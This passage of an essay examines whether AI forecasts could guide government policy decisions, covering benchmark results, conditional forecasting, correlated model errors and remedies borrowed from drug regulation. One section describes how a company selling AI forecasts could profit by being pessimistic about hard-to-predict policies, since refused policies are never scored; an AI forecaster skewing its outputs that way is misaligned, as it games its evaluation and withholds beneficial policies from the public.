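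AI systems may also add little to existing markets. Some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had convincingly beaten that price. If an AI system mostly repeats market prices, it may do worse on a new policy that nobody has traded on.

AI forecasts are close to good human ones on short-term questions and much cheaper. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

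### Can AI predict what a policy would do?

A decision rule needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test.

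The most encouraging evidence comes from Vivalt's study. She gave AI models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict each treatment's effect. She then compared the predictions with results that came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies assigned treatments at random, so their results measured what the treatments caused.

For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, she had 862 predictions from 21 papers. The median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, that would be less than one point. Because most effects are small, the fairer comparison is with simple guesses:

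| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Predict no effect | 0.040 |

The predictions were also fairly well calibrated. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 higher on average. If policy forecasts were this good, the margin would need to be little more than the cost of making the change.

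National policies are probably harder to predict than the treatments tested in experiments. Giving cash to 1,000 households barely affects local prices or wages, but giving it to everyone might change them. Researchers also choose treatments they can test and describe them in detail. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when plans were longer, so a forecast for a vague bill might be poor.

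Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, ran a small test of predictions about real rule changes. They asked four AI models and 12 people whether activity on a Chinese social network's fact-checking service would rise, fall or stay about the same after each of five changes. GPT-6 Astra answered 67% of 40 questions correctly, the other three models scored between 39% and 53%, and the people averaged 50%. Simulations based on the models' estimates matched the daily changes in activity very poorly.

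The 40 questions covered only five rule changes, and Fan and colleagues don't claim that the changes caused the outcomes. All five changes also happened by October 2025, before GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, so that data may have included their results.

Another approach is to have an AI model play the part of each person in an experiment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) shows that the errors of these simulations vary widely with the treatment, the outcome and the wording of the instructions. The simulated people can give realistic answers even when the simulation predicts the wrong treatment effect.

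### Why good scores may not carry over

#### Governments adopt policies for a reason

An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a stimulus law always raises welfare by 2. Without it, welfare is 100 in a normal year and 90 in a recession. Recessions happen in 40% of years, and the government adopts the law in 90% of recessions and 10% of normal years.

Average welfare is then 93.4 in years with the law and 99.3 in years without it. The difference arises because most years with the law are recession years, but a forecaster who reported it would conclude that the law does harm. No positive margin can correct this mistake, because the forecast has the wrong sign.

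Comparing recessions with recessions and normal years with normal years gives the right answer, +2. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI system could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast one by one. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect.

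#### Forecasters may benefit from refusals

If a government scores forecasts only for the policies it adopts, a forecaster has a reason to be pessimistic about policies that are hard to predict. The government then rejects those policies, and nobody can show that the forecasts were wrong. A company selling AI forecasts could have much the same incentive as a drug regulator who fears blame.

The problem also affects markets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes Othman and Sandholm's result that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen. This is another reason to decide a few cases at random.

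#### Several models may make the same mistake

Averaging several forecasts works best when their errors are independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If k forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

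variance of the average's error ÷ variance of one forecast's error = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k

The square root of this ratio shows how much averaging reduces the typical error.

| Correlation of errors | Reduction with 3 forecasts | With 10 forecasts | With any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 47% | at most 55% |
| 0.77 | 8% | 11% | at most 12% |

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how often the models make the same avoidable mistake. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the result (0 or 1), so two perfect forecasters who both said 70% would have identical errors whatever happened. The models were from an older generation, but newer ones may not be more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors.

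Human-built models can have the same problem. When researchers combined American forecasts of COVID-19 cases, accuracy improved by 34%, according to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025). If the models had been unbiased and their errors independent, the improvement would have been 97%.

A larger margin is a poor defence against errors that all the models share. If every model overrates one kind of policy and underrates another, a larger margin also blocks more of the underrated kind. Measuring and correcting the bias for each kind would be better.

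#### Proposers can search for flattering forecasts

Because AI forecasts are cheap, people could test many versions of a proposal and submit the one with the highest forecast. Suppose none of the versions has any effect, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone tests 1,000 versions, there is a 74% chance that at least one will have a forecast above 3.

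Similar versions would share some errors, which lowers that chance. But scoring the versions with a second model might not help much. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, a worthless version that scored 3.2 on the first would score about 2.5 on the second, on average. A government could keep its official forecasting system private until proposals are final, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

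#### The welfare measure may leave things out

A forecast can correctly predict a policy's effect on measured welfare but miss harms that the measure doesn't cover. Similarly, the heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. If a government measures only income, it could adopt a policy that makes people richer but sicker, however large the forecast gain.

Long delays make governments more likely to judge forecasts by substitute measures. A school reform may take 20 years to affect earnings, so a government that wants to check its forecasts soon will use test scores instead, much as drug companies use surrogate endpoints. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested his view properly.

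### Does a written margin remove the regulator's bias?

A written margin would remove some of the bias. An official who must adopt every proposal that passes can't refuse one just because it might cause a scandal, and can blame the rule if the policy fails. A published number is also easier to challenge than the FDA's case-by-case judgement.

But somebody has to choose the margin, and that person may fear blame as drug regulators do. When an adopted policy fails, journalists will ask why the margin wasn't higher, while few people will ever demand a lower one.

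Even with the best margin, a government would regularly adopt harmful proposals. In the earlier model with good forecasts, a government that considered 50 proposals a year would adopt about three harmful ones. If it raised the margin after each failure and never lowered it, the margin would soon be too high. The FDA's two-trial requirement lasted for decades even though Congress never wrote it into law, and a margin set by statute could be even harder to change.

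Officials could also bring their caution into the forecasts themselves. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". That may be sensible for predicting news. But if a government used the same instruction to forecast a policy's effect, the estimate could be pulled towards zero before anyone applied the margin, and the policy would then face the same caution twice.

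Well-organised groups could push the other way. Just as AIDS activists won faster drug reviews, an industry might win a lower margin for its own proposals.

No study has tracked how a government's margin changes after failures. The drug record suggests that a written margin would preserve the bias unless someone were required to review refusals as well as failures.

### Remedies from drug regulation

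#### Margins scaled to the stakes

Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best drug threshold varies greatly between diseases, so one margin for every policy is probably wrong too. For a policy with a calibrated forecast and an easy repeal, a simple rule would be

margin = cost of the change + chance of repeal × cost of repeal

If the change costs 0.2 and repeal costs 0.5 and has a 30% chance of being needed, the margin is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. For a policy that could cause a disaster, the government could ask for a separate estimate of that risk, triple it and see whether the policy still passes. In the earlier example, tripling a 0.5% risk turned a gain into a loss.

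The weakness is that someone has to judge the stakes, and a policy's supporters will call it easy to repeal while its opponents call it a possible disaster. That judgement can change the answer a great deal, as with the pancreatic cancer threshold.

#### Provisional adoption

A government could adopt a promising policy for a few years and require a study of its effects, as the FDA does with accelerated approval. Drug companies often failed to deliver the follow-up studies they promised. A provisional policy should therefore expire unless the study is finished and shows a benefit, which would give the policy's supporters a reason to complete the study.

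The study also needs a comparison group. If a policy raises local income by 1% but income varies by 2% a year for other reasons, one national result shows very little. Trying the policy in 100 randomly chosen towns and comparing them with 100 others would reduce the standard error to about 0.3%, small enough to detect the effect.

Some policies can't be tested with a temporary or local trial. A company won't build a factory for a tax break that may end in three years, so a temporary version could fail even if a permanent one would succeed. A treaty or an interest rate can't be tried town by town.

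#### Limits on delay

The user-fee deadlines shortened drug reviews. A decision market already closes quickly, so a government would need deadlines for the steps around it, such as checking a proposal and putting it on the agenda. The government could also order a new forecast each year for proposals that narrowly missed the margin, so that supporters don't have to start again.

Carpenter's disputed research suggests that officials may make worse decisions under deadlines. An official who is running out of time can also just reject the proposal, though requiring written reasons for a rejection would help with this. Each yearly forecast should take account of the earlier ones, so that bad policies don't eventually pass by luck.

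#### Published estimates of what refusals cost

Kazman wanted the FDA to publish the number of people who might die during each review. A government that uses forecasts could do something similar with little extra work, because it already has an estimate for every proposal it refused. It could publish a yearly list of refused proposals with positive forecasts and the total gain it had forecast from them.

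The total would be misleading if the forecasts were poor. In the earlier model, a proposal with a raw forecast of 3 has an expected effect of +2.2 when forecasts are good, but −0.2 when they are poor. The list would show a loss of 3 either way. Kazman's estimate for misoprostol was too high for a similar reason.

Adopting a few refused proposals at random, or trying them in some towns, would show how much to trust the list. But the list would still leave out policies that people never proposed because the margin looked too high.
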